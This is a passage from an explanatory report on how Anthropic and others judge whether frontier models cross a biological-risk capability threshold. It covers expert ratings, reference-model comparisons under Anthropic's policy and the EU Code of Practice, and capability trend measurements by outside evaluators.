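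One measure stayed fairly constant between April and September. Both times, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. Under a threshold Anthropic set in April, the ratings would count as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. On a panel of 13, that would be five people. By September, no expert had given any model a 4.

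By that measure, the models had not moved towards the threshold. However, the scale is coarse, so a model could go from barely earning a 3 to almost earning a 4 from every expert and still receive no 4s.

### Mythos 5.2 and the problem of a sudden jump

In November, Anthropic released its next leading model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which have different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos, for example for biomedical research. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

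Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict. The commentator quotes results from an exercise in which teams again had 16 hours:

- graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the slightly older Opus 5.5;
- no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility;
- of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

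The saving rose by 79% from one model to the next. But 15 days is far less than the 72.5 days that graders had estimated for Mythos 5 in June. The later exercise involved different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the newer model was less useful.

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic should explain what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Without that explanation, outsiders can see that the scores are rising but can't tell how far they are from the threshold. Mowshowitz also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

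The reasons behind the verdicts make this doubt plausible. Anthropic found that its models lacked original ideas in April, June and September, while they improved at other things. Suppose that replacing an expert takes three abilities, each scored out of 10, and that a model must reach 8 in all of them:

| Model | Knowledge of research | Technical design | Original ideas | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
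| A | 6 | 6 | 3 | Not crossed |
| B | 8 | 7 | 3 | Not crossed |
| C | 9 | 9 | 3 | Not crossed |
| D | 9 | 9 | 8 | Crossed |

From A to C, the average score rises from 5 to 7, but the weakest ability stays at 3. Someone tracking only the weakest ability would see no change before model D, while someone tracking only the average would see steady progress but couldn't tell which increase would matter. The weakest ability could also improve after release, without any change in the weights, if users prompted the model better or connected it to better tools. In June, Anthropic expected better prompting and tools to reduce two of the weaknesses that reviewers had found, invented citations and a tendency to lose track of constraints.

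Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 was model D, because its improvements were modest in every area. The concern is about a later release.

One response is to add earlier thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. It points out that Anthropic already added protections for Mythos 5 without a CB-2 verdict, so many decisions happen between the two thresholds. For example, a warning level of 5 for original ideas could help if that score rose gradually, but it would give no warning if the score jumped from 3 to 8 in a single release.

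More frequent testing would also help, but the informative tests require a lot of human work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment depends heavily on these tests.

### When Anthropic relies on an earlier model

Anthropic doesn't repeat every test for every release. Its policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic says it may skip laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for some models that don't advance the frontier, because those tests are unlikely to change the assessment.

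Several verdicts in 2026 relied on this kind of comparison:

- In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.
- In June, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5, which scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research.
- In July, Opus 5 passed the CB-2 check because Anthropic judged it less capable than Mythos 5 in that area.

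If Mythos 5 is below the threshold and the ranking is right that Opus 5 is no more capable, Opus 5 is below the threshold too. Chaining such comparisons is also harmless because, unlike a limit on how much capability can rise at each step, they allow no increase at any step.

Opus 5 was hard to rank, however, because Anthropic found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. In a small experiment to separate the two, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early copy of Opus 5 tried twice at different settings, producing 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, where it got stuck checking its own work.

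That is a large difference, but it comes from one attempt by Mythos 5 and two by Opus 5. The reference model was also risky to rely on, because Anthropic had placed it near the threshold. A small mistake in the ranking doesn't matter when the reference is far below a threshold, but when it is just below, the mistake could hide the fact that a model has crossed it. Anthropic treated the experiment as additional information and acknowledged that it had not run such experiments at scale.

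When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic can't rely on its verdict on an earlier model. In June, Anthropic said it had assessed Mythos 5 directly against a separate threshold for automating AI research because there was no stronger model whose verdict could cover it.

The rule about "significantly more capable" models has a less obvious weakness, which is that the reference can move. Suppose that capability had a single score, that Anthropic had analysed a model with a score of 100, and that an increase of 10 counted as significant. The next two models score 106 and 112:

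- If Anthropic doesn't analyse the model with 106, it has to compare the model with 112 to the one with 100. The increase is 12, so it must publish an analysis.
- If Anthropic voluntarily analyses the model with 106, that model becomes the reference. The increase is only 6, so the rule no longer requires an analysis of the model with 112.

Being more open about one model can therefore remove the duty to analyse the next. This weakness is limited to when Anthropic must publish an analysis. CB-2 stays the same when the reference changes, and in practice Anthropic has published a verdict with each of the releases described here.

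Earlier versions of the policy were more precise. From October 2024, Anthropic had to assess a model comprehensively if its test results matched a fourfold increase in effective computing power since the last comprehensively assessed model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Small changes over several releases therefore counted together under both conditions.

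### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a more detailed rule. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Before releasing one in the EU, a company has to identify and assess the large-scale risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

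Some of the duties are lighter if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. To serve as a reference, a model must normally meet three conditions:

- it has been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its report;
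- the company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes if the company developed it;
- there is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet its own conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, although the company can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk. The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison.

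A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. The company still has to assess it before release.

This makes a chain of references possible. The reference model doesn't have to be the company's first, and the Code doesn't expressly exclude a model that itself qualified by comparison. Such a model appears to meet the conditions for a reference once it has completed its own assessment and the AI Office has the report. Minor increases could then add up, as they do under a step limit, while outside evaluators might have examined only the first model.

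The full assessment limits this problem, because the company must decide each time whether the total risk is acceptable, not just whether it has increased. But the company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the chain removes outside evaluators just when gradual change would make a second opinion useful. A company could avoid the problem by also comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders examined, much as US guidance recommends comparing an updated medical device with both its original and its latest version.

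### Measurements repeated by outside organisations

An organisation that gives the same test to every generation of models can measure a trend, which a series of "not crossed" verdicts can't show. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the models it tested in early 2024 completed about 10% of entry-level cybersecurity tasks, and by late 2025 the figure was about 50%. If the threshold had been 60%, no model would have crossed it, but the trend would have suggested that one soon would.

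METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues estimated how long each of 170 tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person. They then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes by early 2025.

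A developer can use a trend like this to estimate when its models will reach a threshold. If the threshold were 16 hours, getting there from 50 minutes would take a little over four doublings, or about 30 months at that rate. The estimate would be too long if progress sped up, and a trend in software doesn't measure how close a model is to replacing experts in biology. CB-2 has no comparable scale, so nobody can make the same calculation for it.

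Outsiders can also use measurements to challenge a company's verdict more directly when the threshold includes a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

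The two figures may not measure the same thing. In April, Anthropic argued that doubling each researcher's output would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.
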